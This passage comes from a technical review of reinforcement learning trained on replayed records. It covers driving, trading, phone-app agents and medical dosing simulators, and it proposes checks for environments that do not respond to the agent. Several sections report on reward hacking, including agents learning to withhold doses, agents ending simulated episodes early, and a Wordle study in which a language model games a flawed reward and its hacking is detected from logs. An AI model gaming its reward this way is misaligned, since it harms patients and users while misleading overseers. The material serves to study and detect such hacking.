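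Kothari, Perone and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in *DriverGym* when they trained a policy in replayed traffic and tested it on 100 scenes. Their reward was the negative distance from the human driver's position. Their policy had fewer front collisions (4.3 against 9) and side collisions (6 against 12.3) than the better of two policies trained by imitation, but more rear collisions (27 against 7). They attribute the rear collisions to a passive driving style. We can't tell from these counts alone how many of the cars behind would have braked in real traffic.

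Replay can also make aggressive driving look safe. If a recorded driver slowed down to let the human merge, that car will slow down at the same moment in the replay, even if the agent cuts in without signalling. The agent could then learn to expect other drivers to make room for it, although the recorded driver was responding to the human.

### How often replay produces impossible traffic

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, collected 2,636 scenes in which a car departs from its recorded behaviour by changing lane, turning differently or altering its speed. When they replayed the surrounding traffic unchanged, at least one vehicle collided with the car in 83.46% of the scenes. In 98.14%, some vehicle came within half a second of a collision.

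Zhang and colleagues wanted to test models that simulate other drivers, so they deliberately looked for conflicts that a reasonable driver could avoid. Their figures therefore don't estimate how often replay fails in ordinary use. They started with busy scenes, generated alternative paths with a driving program, removed paths that were too similar to the recording or had too little interaction, and checked the rest by hand. They found that sensible departures from a recording can make the replayed traffic impossible. A policy that stays close to the human driver would cause far fewer conflicts.

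Responsive simulations also have errors. In nuPlan, responsive cars follow the centre of their lane and adjust their speed with a standard formula called the Intelligent Driver Model. Even in this mode, the simulator replays pedestrians and cyclists from its logs, because Karnchanachari and colleagues considered their behaviour too hard to model. *TorchDriveEnv* (Lavington, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares simulators, including some whose other cars follow recordings, fixed rules, policies trained by reinforcement learning, or models learned from human driving.

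Neither kind of test is a perfect standard. When Jaeger and colleagues ran the human driver's own recorded path through both nuPlan modes, it scored 93.5 out of 100 in replayed traffic but only 80.3 in responsive traffic, where collisions were more common. The score fell because the simulated cars moved differently from the real ones, and a fixed recording could not adapt to them.

### Replayed traffic by choice

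Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, defend non-reactive training. Their reward measures how closely the agent's car follows the recorded human driver, with one term for position and one for speed. The position term is

exp(−α · δ / (κ + ε))

where δ is the distance between the agent's car and the human's, and κ is how far the human moved in the last step. The constant α sets how strict the reward is, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero when the human is stationary. At higher speeds, the formula tolerates a larger distance.

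Canevaro and colleagues argue that this reward needs replayed traffic, because if other cars responded to the agent, the human's recorded path might no longer be sensible to follow. They also end the episode if the agent's car leaves the drivable area, hits something or strays too far from the human's path, so training stays in situations where the recorded traffic is still approximately believable.

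The design avoids the problem of standing still, because a stationary car soon falls behind the human and loses reward. It resembles the dosing reward for agreement with a clinician, but an agent rewarded for agreement on a fully replayed patient record can learn only to copy doses. The driving agent has to learn how steering and acceleration move its car, and how to return to the path after a mistake. It can learn these effects from a replay because the simulator represents them properly, but it can't learn how other drivers would respond to it.

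Canevaro and colleagues compared this training method with others, using the same small neural network for each. In responsive traffic, a policy trained only to imitate logged actions scored 32.36, a combination of imitation and reinforcement learning based on the approach of Lu and colleagues scored 78.05, and the new method scored 86.51. The next table compares the new method with other planners on the same set of nuPlan scenes. The figures for the human's path and for CaRL come from Jaeger and colleagues.

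| Planner | Replayed traffic | Responsive traffic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human's recorded path | 93.5 | 80.3 | −13.2 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 82.8 | −7.1 |
| Flow Planner | 90.4 | 83.3 | −7.1 |
| DriveMLP | 90.4 | 86.5 | −3.9 |
| CaRL | 91.3 | 90.6 | −0.7 |

Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner learn from recordings by imitation. DriveMLP scored no higher than Flow Planner in replayed traffic but 3.2 points higher in responsive traffic, which it never encountered in training. On a second set of scenes, it scored below several imitation planners in replayed traffic but above all of them in responsive traffic, so ranking the planners on replay alone would have missed its advantage.

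CaRL scores higher still, but Canevaro and colleagues left it out of their comparison because its reward relies on traffic rules. The car earns reward for the share of the route it completes, so it gets no progress reward for standing still. Minor violations such as speeding reduce the reward, and a collision ends the episode. Because nuPlan simulations always last 15 seconds, even if the car has already finished its route, Jaeger and colleagues added a small bonus to that version for every further moment without a serious violation.

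The results give replay limited support, because a reward that keeps the agent near the recorded driver can produce a policy that copes with simple responsive traffic. They don't show that such a policy could handle a difficult merge, since the Intelligent Driver Model is a crude substitute for human drivers and the pedestrians don't respond at all.

### Planners that barely look at the road

In an open-loop driving test, neither the traffic nor the agent's car responds to the agent's plan. The planner can score well by predicting what the recorded driver did next, and much of that can be predicted from the car's own motion. If a car is travelling at a steady 10 metres per second, a planner without a camera can assume that it will continue straight at that speed and be 30 metres ahead after three seconds. On most stretches of road, this is close to what the human did.

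Zhiqi Li and co-workers examined this problem in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023). On nuScenes, a widely used dataset in which most scenes involve driving straight, a simple network that received only the car's ego status (its speed, acceleration and turning rate) had errors comparable to those of advanced planners that used cameras. The test could therefore barely distinguish a planner that interpreted the road correctly from one that received no images of it.

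The car's motion can also reveal what the human driver noticed. If a pedestrian steps into the road, the recorded car starts to slow down, and the planner receives that deceleration as an input. The planner can then predict more braking without detecting the pedestrian. Once the planner controls the car, this clue disappears, because the car won't slow down until the planner brakes. A dosing agent that observes the clinician's earlier doses has the same advantage on recorded data, and loses it when it sets the doses itself.

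One response was a new test, *NAVSIM*, published by Daniel Dauner and co-workers in 2024, which concentrates on scenes where simply continuing the car's current motion fails. It carries out each plan for four seconds in replayed traffic and scores the result for collisions, progress and comfort. A network with only ego status scored about 66 out of 100, compared with about 84 for a system with cameras and a laser scanner. The other cars still don't react to the plan, but over four seconds their behaviour has less time to become unrealistic.

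Another response is to change the training. Canevaro and colleagues report that additional information about the car's own motion lowers Diffusion Planner's closed-loop driving score by nearly 10 points, while the same kind of information improved DriveMLP. They suggest that an agent that controls its own car during training learns how its speed should affect its next action, whereas imitating recordings encourages an agent to continue whatever the human driver was doing. This explanation fits the results, but other differences between the two planners may also contribute.

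Some experiments give the planner the answer more directly. Jaeger and colleagues point out that the public data for Waymax, another simulator based on recordings, lacks the route information a planner needs. Several research teams have used the human driver's path instead. Depending on how much of that path the planner receives, it may be given the human's choice of lane or even the exact line the human drove, which makes steering trivial.

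### Recorded prices and recorded orders

Replayed prices are adequate for a small investor, but not for one whose orders are large enough to move the price. Suppose an agent expects a share price to rise by $0.05, and trading costs $0.01 per share. In an invented market, buying q shares also raises the average price paid by k·q. The expected profit is then

0.04q − kq²

On a recorded price history, k is zero, so profit grows with every share and the agent should buy as many as it is allowed to. If the limit is 10,000 shares, the agent makes $400 in the replay. If k is really $0.00001, that order raises the average price by $0.10 per share and loses $600. The best order at that k is 2,000 shares, for a profit of $40.

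Buying shares changes the agent's holdings, and the replay calculates this change correctly. A predicted gain can therefore outweigh the trading fee, so the fee doesn't push the agent towards inaction as a drug penalty does. But the replay wrongly omits a cost that grows with the size of the order, so it encourages trades that are too large.

A more detailed form of replay uses recorded buy and sell orders instead of prices. The simulator feeds these orders into an artificial exchange, where the agent trades against them. Tucker Balch and co-workers call this *market replay* in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (2019), which compares it with an alternative. A large purchase uses up the cheapest offers and moves on to more expensive ones, so the agent pays for at least part of its effect on the price. But the recorded traders' later orders do not change in response to the purchase.

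Replaying recorded orders can distort the estimated cost of splitting a large order into smaller ones. If recorded sellers keep arriving at the old price, each part of the order looks cheap, although real sellers might notice the demand and ask for more. Higher prices might also attract more sellers in a real market, in which case the replay would make the later parts look too expensive. The direction of the error depends on how other traders would respond, which a recording of orders doesn't show.

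As an alternative to market replay, Balch and co-workers describe an interactive simulation in which artificial traders respond to current prices. They used both methods to study the effect of orders of different sizes. The simulated market responds to the agent, but it is unclear whether its traders behave like real ones. Market replay has realistic orders but almost no response to the agent. A strategy that does well in only one of the two probably depends on that method's weakness. Success in both is better evidence, though not proof, that the strategy would work with real money.

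### Recorded screens and conversations

Language models can operate software by looking at a screen, choosing an action such as a tap or text to type, and looking at the next screen. Live training requires many running phones or computers, so developers often use recordings of people completing tasks. At each recorded step, the model proposes an action and earns reward if it matches the person's action. The next screen comes from the recording whether or not the two actions match.

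Suppose the task is to book a table for 7 o'clock. The model taps 6 o'clock, but the person in the recording tapped 7, so the next screen shows 7 o'clock selected. The model loses reward for the mismatch but never has to deal with the wrong booking, so it can't learn how to go back and fix it. It would lose the same reward for using the search box where the person used the menu, even if both led to the same booking.

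As with replayed doses, only the immediate reward matters, so the best action at each step is the one most likely to match what the person did. Rewarding agreement in this way can teach useful behaviour if the recorded people were competent, but matching single steps is easier than finishing a task. If one mistake is enough to fail, a model with an independent 90% chance of taking the right action at each step will complete only about 35% of ten-step tasks.

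Recorded conversations have the same problem. If a support agent in a recording asked for an email address and the model asks for an order number, the customer's next message still contains an email address. If a designer rewards the model for the customer's recorded satisfaction at the end and subtracts a small penalty for each word the model writes, the best reply is an empty one, by the same derivation as for drug doses.

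*UI-S1* (2025), by Zhengxi Lu and co-workers, describes *semi-online* reinforcement learning, a method meant to recover some of the benefits of live training. The model works through a recorded task with its own earlier actions and reasoning in its history, instead of a history copied from the recording. If its action matches the recorded one, it moves on to the next recorded screen, which is a realistic result of that action provided the app behaves the same way each time.

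If the model's action doesn't match the recorded one, a "patch" replaces it with the recorded action before the task continues. The history therefore pairs each new screen with the action that produced it, which avoids the false transitions of a simple replay. Unlike the news-article method, semi-online training corrects a mismatch and continues, so it preserves more of a long task, although the model didn't choose every action in the resulting history.

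The method also credits each step with discounted rewards from later steps. This makes sense only because the model's own reasoning stays in the history, where it can affect those steps. In a task such as copying a price from one app into a message in another, the model might write the price down at the second step and need it at the fifth. Semi-online training can reward that note when the fifth step is correct, whereas ordinary step-by-step training gives it no credit. The environment is partly replayed, since the screens follow the recording but the notes depend on what the model does.

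Zhengxi Lu and co-workers tested a 7-billion-parameter model on tasks in which software responded to its actions. It scored 12.0 points higher than the model they started from on AndroidWorld, a benchmark that runs apps on a simulated phone, and 23.8 points higher on a benchmark based on Android in the Wild, a collection of recorded phone tasks. They also proposed a score computed by running the model through recorded tasks with its own history, and found that it tracked live performance better than ordinary step-by-step scores did.

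These gains show that skills learned from recordings can carry over to live software. But the model can't see the screen that would have followed a wrong tap, because nobody recorded it, and the method counts a valid alternative route as a mistake. A model that needs to recover from its own errors, or to find a shorter route than the person did, has to practise somewhere its actions change the screen.

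## Detecting the failure and repairing the training set-up

A developer can check before training starts whether an environment responds to the agent's actions. This check is useful because training on a replayed record produces no error message, and the reward curve rises normally.

### Four checks before training

The simplest check is to run the same patient twice with different doses and compare the readings. In the toy example, one run could give no insulin and the other 5 units at every step. On the replayed record, both runs return readings of 220, 240, 200 and 160, so the environment fails. In an environment where each unit lowers every later reading by 10 mg/dL, the run without insulin returns 240, 300, 300 and 280, and the other returns 190, 200, 150 and 80. This environment passes because the readings differ and more insulin leads to lower glucose.

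Both runs in the comparison need the same random numbers for meals and sensor noise, or the readings will differ by chance. They have to cover several hours of simulated time, because insulin takes longer than one five-minute step to act. The comparison should also leave out any part of the observation that lists the agent's own doses, because the doses will differ even if they have no effect on glucose.

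Offline learning from logged actions has no environment to run, so the equivalent check is to pick some rows of the training data and confirm that each dose matches the medication record and that the next reading was taken after the dose.

The second check is to score a few fixed policies that need no training. The table gives their scores for the toy example under its original reward, with at most 5 units per step.

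| Fixed policy | Total insulin (units) | Score on the replayed record | Score if insulin works |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insulin | 0 | −3.40 | −6.40 |
| Random whole-unit doses from 0 to 5 | 10 on average | −3.60 on average | −4.11 on average |
| The clinician's doses | 12 | −3.64 | −3.64 |
| Maximum dose | 20 | −3.80 | −2.60 |

On the replayed record, every score equals −3.40 minus 0.02 for each unit of insulin, so a plot of score against total dose is a straight line and the set-up fails the test. In the responsive version, the scores no longer fall on a line, and giving no insulin scores lowest. The sign of failure depends on the reward. If the reward has no term for the dose, for example, all four policies get the same score. A high score for zero dosing is a warning but not proof, because some patients don't need the drug, and a large enough dose penalty makes withholding it optimal even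 if the patient responds.

The third check is to record the outcome part and the action part of the return separately. Suppose a developer switches from the clinician's doses to the maximum dose. On the replayed record, the glucose part stays at −3.40 while the drug part worsens from −0.24 to −0.40. In the responsive version, the drug part worsens by the same amount, but the glucose part improves from −3.40 to −2.20. An environment fails the check if the outcome part is identical for every policy on the same patients. Keeping the two parts separate during training also shows whether a rising reward comes from healthier patients or only from smaller doses. When the reward can't be split, as with dose multiplied by improvement, the developer can track a plain health measure, such as the share of time glucose spends in the target range.

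The fourth check is to train a small agent with a discount factor of 0 and again with 0.99, then compare the doses. On a replayed record, the best policy is the same in both cases. In a responsive environment it often differs, because an agent with a discount factor of 0 ignores everything after the next reading.

The toy example shows that a responsive environment can fail this check. One unit of insulin improves the next reading by 0.10 and carries a penalty of 0.02, so even the short-sighted agent treats the patient. With no limit on the dose, both agents give 12 units, then 6, then none. If the penalty were 0.15 per unit, the short-sighted agent would give nothing, but the other agent would still treat, because a unit given at the first step is worth about 0.39 over four readings. A developer may therefore have to raise the drug penalty to make the check informative.

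This is the least reliable of the four checks. Training noise can change a policy, so each setting needs several runs. A penalty for changing the dose also makes the policy depend on the discount factor on a replayed record.

### Auditing a trained policy

An outsider who has a trained policy but no access to the environment that produced it can still change a patient's measurements and see how the recommended dose changes. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* describes three tests of this kind, called counterfactual clinical audits, and applies them to two policies trained on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records.

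The first policy, MedDT, learned to imitate clinicians' doses from inputs that include the patient's past doses. The second, HCT-RL, does not take past doses as input. It uses conservative Q-learning and gives extra weight to doses that clinicians rarely chose. MedDT did better on the usual measures. Its mean squared error in predicting clinicians' doses was 0.0098, compared with 0.0742 for HCT-RL, and its value under fitted Q-evaluation was 65.29, compared with 63.43.

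The first audit adds random noise to creatinine, a marker of kidney function, and leaves the other measurements unchanged. The recommended doses should barely change. Averaged over five training runs, the change was 0.060 for MedDT and 0.032 for HCT-RL. On MIMIC-IV, a later dataset from the same hospital, it was 0.062 for MedDT and 0.003 for HCT-RL.

The second audit changes lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Sepsis guidelines use high lactate as a reason to treat more intensively. The audit sets lactate to 15 levels, from two standard deviations below average to five above, and calculates the average amount of treatment at each. As lactate increased, HCT-RL's treatment rose steadily, by about 10% in total. MedDT's fell by about 15% at moderate to high levels and then partly recovered. The paper attributes MedDT's drop to the comfort-care patients in the data,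 who often had very high lactate.

The third audit lowers blood pressure, first alone and then while raising heart rate and lactate. The vasopressor dose should rise faster in the second case because the patient is sicker. HCT-RL's dose did rise faster, but MedDT's rose at almost the same rate in both cases, and on MIMIC-IV MedDT recommended a lower dose for the sicker patient.

The second and third audits used a single training run of each policy, and the MIMIC-IV test did not include the second audit. The policies also differ in their inputs, training objective and use of value estimates, so the comparison can't show that past doses caused MedDT's errors. Changing one measurement while holding the others fixed can also produce a combination of values that no patient could have.

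A policy that always gives a zero dose would get a perfect score on the first audit, because noise would never change its dose. It would fail the other two, because its dose would stay at zero as the patient got sicker. A similar audit for insulin could raise the glucose reading from 100 to 400 mg/dL and check that the dose rises too. But an agent trained on a replayed record with a bonus for giving insulin above 180 would pass, even though it had learned nothing about what insulin does. The audits compare a policy with existing medical knowledge, so they can expose a policy that contradicts the guidelines but can't show that a policy's advice helps patients. The paper therefore calls them a necessary safety screen and says that policies that pass still need prospective testing.

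### Looking for reward hacking in old logs

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* (2026) tests whether an old policy's logs can show that a new policy is hacking its reward. In the word game Wordle, a player has six guesses at a secret word, and coloured tiles show which guessed letters are in the word and whether they are in the right position. In the experiment, a small language model chose its guesses from 156 words, so the probability of every guess was known exactly. The true objective was to solve the word in as few turns as possible, but the flawed reward was higher for correct letters in the wrong position than for letters in the right one.

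Seven reinforcement-learning runs failed to produce reward hacking, even though in the last two slow play could earn about 1.2 points more than a quick solution, which earned about 2. The author then trained models to imitate a scripted player that collected misplaced letters. One of them solved 64.5% of its games, up from 53.0% for the model it started from. But it took more turns, and its score on the true objective fell from 0.245 to 0.207, a decline that a developer tracking only the share of games solved would have missed.

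The logs contained 2,000 games played by an earlier policy that chose a random word 15% of the time. For each new policy, the table gives the effective sample size as a fraction of the log, and the share of the new policy's guesses that the earlier policy would hardly ever have made except at random.

| New policy | Effective sample size | Unfamiliar guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly different but harmless | 0.64 | 5% |
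| Trained on the flawed reward without hacking it | 0.48 | 2% |
| Worse player | 0.12 | 12% |
| Much better player | 0.03 | 1% |
| Three reward hackers | 0.00 | 15–16% |

A low effective sample size does not identify hacking, because the much better player had also moved far from the old policy. The share of unfamiliar guesses separates the groups better, but a policy missing from the table weakens the pattern. 12% of its guesses were unfamiliar, the same share as for the worse player, yet the author withdrew the claim that it was a hacker. Its true score was 0.051 below the starting model's in the first test, but two repeat runs gave differences of −0.002 and +0.002.

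The first test of that policy used one random number generator for both the secret words and the model's guesses, so policies that took different numbers of turns were tested on different words. A dosing simulator can have the same bug if the agent's random choices affect which patient comes next, and this would distort any comparison of fixed policies.

The experiment also compared one reward-hacking policy with a harmless policy about equally far from the old policy. Four of six statistical warning signs differed between the two in the expected direction, but none met a standard set in advance for detecting hacking rather than distance from the old policy. All the log-based results come from one random seed, one game and one flawed reward, and the hacking policies learned by imitation, so the results are too limited to support a general rule.

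Near-zero dosing might be harder to detect than these hacks. Clinicians often give no drug, so a policy that never treats anyone could make few choices that are rare in the recorded data. The Wordle experiment did not include a hacking policy that used only common moves.

### Returning to the logged doses

The simplest repair is to replace the agent's dose in each transition with the clinician's and use an offline algorithm. This restores the link between dose and outcome, but it brings back confounding and gaps in the data. In the first row of the toy record, glucose rises from 200 to 220 after 2 units of insulin. Only a comparison with similar patients who received no insulin could show that it would otherwise have reached 240.

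A developer who trains a policy on recorded data usually has only a retrospective score to judge it by. Frost and colleagues could check such scores because their training records came from 18 simulated patients. They estimated each policy's value with fitted Q-evaluation, then ran the policies on six other simulated patients to measure their true performance.

The estimates were reasonably accurate for policies trained on the original data. For policies trained on data averaged into two- or four-hour windows, they predicted 1.5-fold to threefold improvements over the recorded treatment, but the policies only matched that treatment or did worse. The evaluation used the same averaged data as the training, so it contained the same false pairings of doses and outcomes.

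The estimates were also accurate for the weaker policies trained on data with a new decision every ten minutes, so an accurate estimate did not guarantee a good policy.

Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the real time between decisions and using it to set the discount. If a dose stays in place for an hour, or six ten-minute steps, the learning target multiplies the value of the next state by γ⁶ instead of γ. With γ at 0.99, γ⁶ is about 0.94.

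The experiment tested only one kind of retrospective score and used few measurements per patient, so results on hospital data might differ. Other teams could still copy the design to test their own software. They could generate records from simulated patients, run their whole training process on those records, and let the trained policy treat new simulated patients. If the policy gives almost no insulin to patients who need it, the team has found the fault before using any hospital data.

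### Simulators based on physiology

A simulator lets an agent try doses that no clinician has given. The UVA/Padova simulator models type 1 diabetes, with separate settings for each virtual patient's insulin sensitivity, sugar stores and speed of digestion. It has 300 virtual patients, although the version that Frost and colleagues used has 30. Researchers can use it in place of animal studies before they test an artificial pancreas on people.

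In such a simulator, a small drug penalty no longer makes zero dosing optimal, but the reward still needs safeguards, such as a penalty for ending an episode early, against ordinary reward hacking.

Most conditions have no comparable simulator. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, built simulators for sepsis and for acute hypotension, which is dangerously low blood pressure. They combined simplified physiological equations with neural networks fitted to individual patients' records. The reward in the hypotension simulator is

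r = m(pressure) − 0.8u² − 0.5 · max(0, lactate − 2)

where u is the vasopressor dose as a fraction of the maximum. The pressure term m is 1 anywhere between 65 and 80 mmHg. Below 65 it is 1 − ((65 − pressure)/12.5)², and it falls in the same way above 80, to a minimum of −2 on either side.

Wang and colleagues made the reward level off at higher blood pressures because the maximum dose could be optimal if the reward kept rising. They added the dose penalty because too much vasopressor can starve the gut of blood and raise lactate, and they squared the dose because the drug's toxicity does not rise in proportion to it.

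This reward can still favour undertreatment. At a pressure of 60, the pressure term is 0.84. If a patient needed half the maximum dose to reach 65, the pressure term would rise to 1, but the dose penalty would subtract 0.20, for a total of 0.80. Leaving lactate aside, the agent would score slightly higher by not treating. At a pressure of 50, the pressure term is −0.44, so a dose that restored normal pressure would add much more to the reward than its penalty would subtract.

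The sepsis simulator has a more basic problem. Its reward penalizes vasopressors twice, once directly and once by subtracting an organ-failure score that rises with the vasopressor dose. Blood pressure, which the drug is meant to raise, is not among the six simulated measurements. In the printed equations, vasopressors only raise lactate and reduce urine output, so any benefit would have to come from the fitted neural network.

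A simulator like this could pass the first check because its measurements respond to the dose, but an agent trained in it could still learn to withhold the drug. The developer also has to check that the measurements change in the right direction.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that any simulator built from treatment records can match those records closely and still be wrong about doses the patient did not receive, because each patient received only one sequence of treatments. Checking the simulator against a second set of hospital records would not solve this. They present MedGym as a way to compare algorithms and caution against using it to predict the effects of real treatment.

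### Simulators learned from data

In *Sepsis World Model*, Kiani, Wang and Xu (2019) built a simulator entirely from neural networks, which predicted a sepsis patient's next state, whether the hospital stay would end and whether the patient would survive. They then trained deep Q-networks on the simulator to choose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

When the reward depended only on survival, the agent's choices clustered around a single action and its episodes were very short. Kiani and colleagues suspect that the simulator had overfitted to a small set of treatments that preceded good outcomes in the data. They added a penalty for intensive treatment, which made the doses less extreme, but in one version of the simulator the choices became even less varied. When the reward also counted changes in organ failure and lactate at each step, the mix of actions was more realistic.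 The episodes were still too short, probably because the network that predicted the end of a stay had overfitted.

That network had an accuracy of about 97%, but a network that never predicted an ending would also be right most of the time, since most time steps are not the last of a stay. The network only has to wrongly predict a quick recovery in a few situations for an agent to exploit it.

Training on a replayed record could also produce a policy that always picks the same action. Running two different dose sequences would distinguish this fault from one in a learned simulator, because a learned simulator's predictions normally change with the dose.

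A common safeguard is to stop the simulation when it produces an implausible patient. *ALPACA* (Brady and Yeh, 2026) does this in a simulator of Alzheimer's disease. Its neural network, trained on the records of 1,905 people, predicts a patient's condition in six-month steps for up to 11 years. The agent chooses among 17 treatment options, and its reward is proportional to the change in the patient's memory score. If any measurement moves more than three standard deviations from its average in the training data, the episode ends and the reward for that step is zero. Brady and Yeh chose zero so that the agent would neither gain nor lose from the simulator's errors and would have less chance to exploit them.

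An agent may prefer a reward of zero if the patient is getting worse. Without medication, the average reward was −0.95 per step, so an agent facing such losses could raise its total by pushing a measurement out of bounds to end the episode.

The published averages suggest that some agents did have shorter episodes. Dividing total reward by reward per step gives about 19 steps without medication, 12 or 13 for the best-scoring agent and about 11 for another. These figures are rough and don't show why the episodes were shorter. If the episodes ended early, the simulated patients had less time to decline, which would make the best agent's final memory score (−0.46, compared with −1.53 without medication) look better than it should.

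Brady and Yeh also analysed which patient features influenced the agents' choices. The features made medical sense, which Brady and Yeh took as evidence that the simulator did not encourage reward hacking. But the analysis can't rule out that agents ended episodes early, because an agent could use medically sensible features to decide when to end an episode.

A designer could remove the incentive to end an episode early by subtracting the decline expected over the remaining years from the reward whenever that happens. Limits on single measurements would still miss impossible combinations of values that are each normal on their own. The designer could also penalise the agent wherever the model is uncertain, which is a form of pessimism.

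### Testing on patients

Testing a policy in a simulator doesn't check whether the simulator's predictions are right, so a policy that does well there still has to be tested on people. Guangyu Wang and co-workers did this in 2023 with the insulin-dosing system for type 2 diabetes described earlier, which learned partly from clinicians' doses and partly from a model of the patient. The model's predicted glucose determined the reward, so the agent could increase its reward by treating high glucose.

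The team first compared the system's doses with those of physicians. In a blinded review, the system did better than junior and mid-level doctors. A trial with 16 hospital patients followed. The main outcome, average daily glucose measured by finger-prick tests, fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre (about 200 to 155 mg/dL).

A policy that had learned to withhold insulin would be unlikely to produce such a fall in glucose. But glucose often improves in hospital anyway, because staff control meals and adjust treatment. Without a control group, the trial could not show how much of the improvement was due to the system.

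In a randomised trial published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025, Zhen Ying and co-workers assigned 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes to insulin doses chosen by either an AI system or physicians. Glucose was in the target range about 76% of the time with the AI system and about 74% with the physicians, so the system met the trial's standard for being no worse than physicians. The trial tested the dosing advice as a whole, so we can't tell from it how much any one part of the system's training contributed. Both trials took place in hospitals, and the results may not carry over to people who manage their own insulin, meals and exercise at home.
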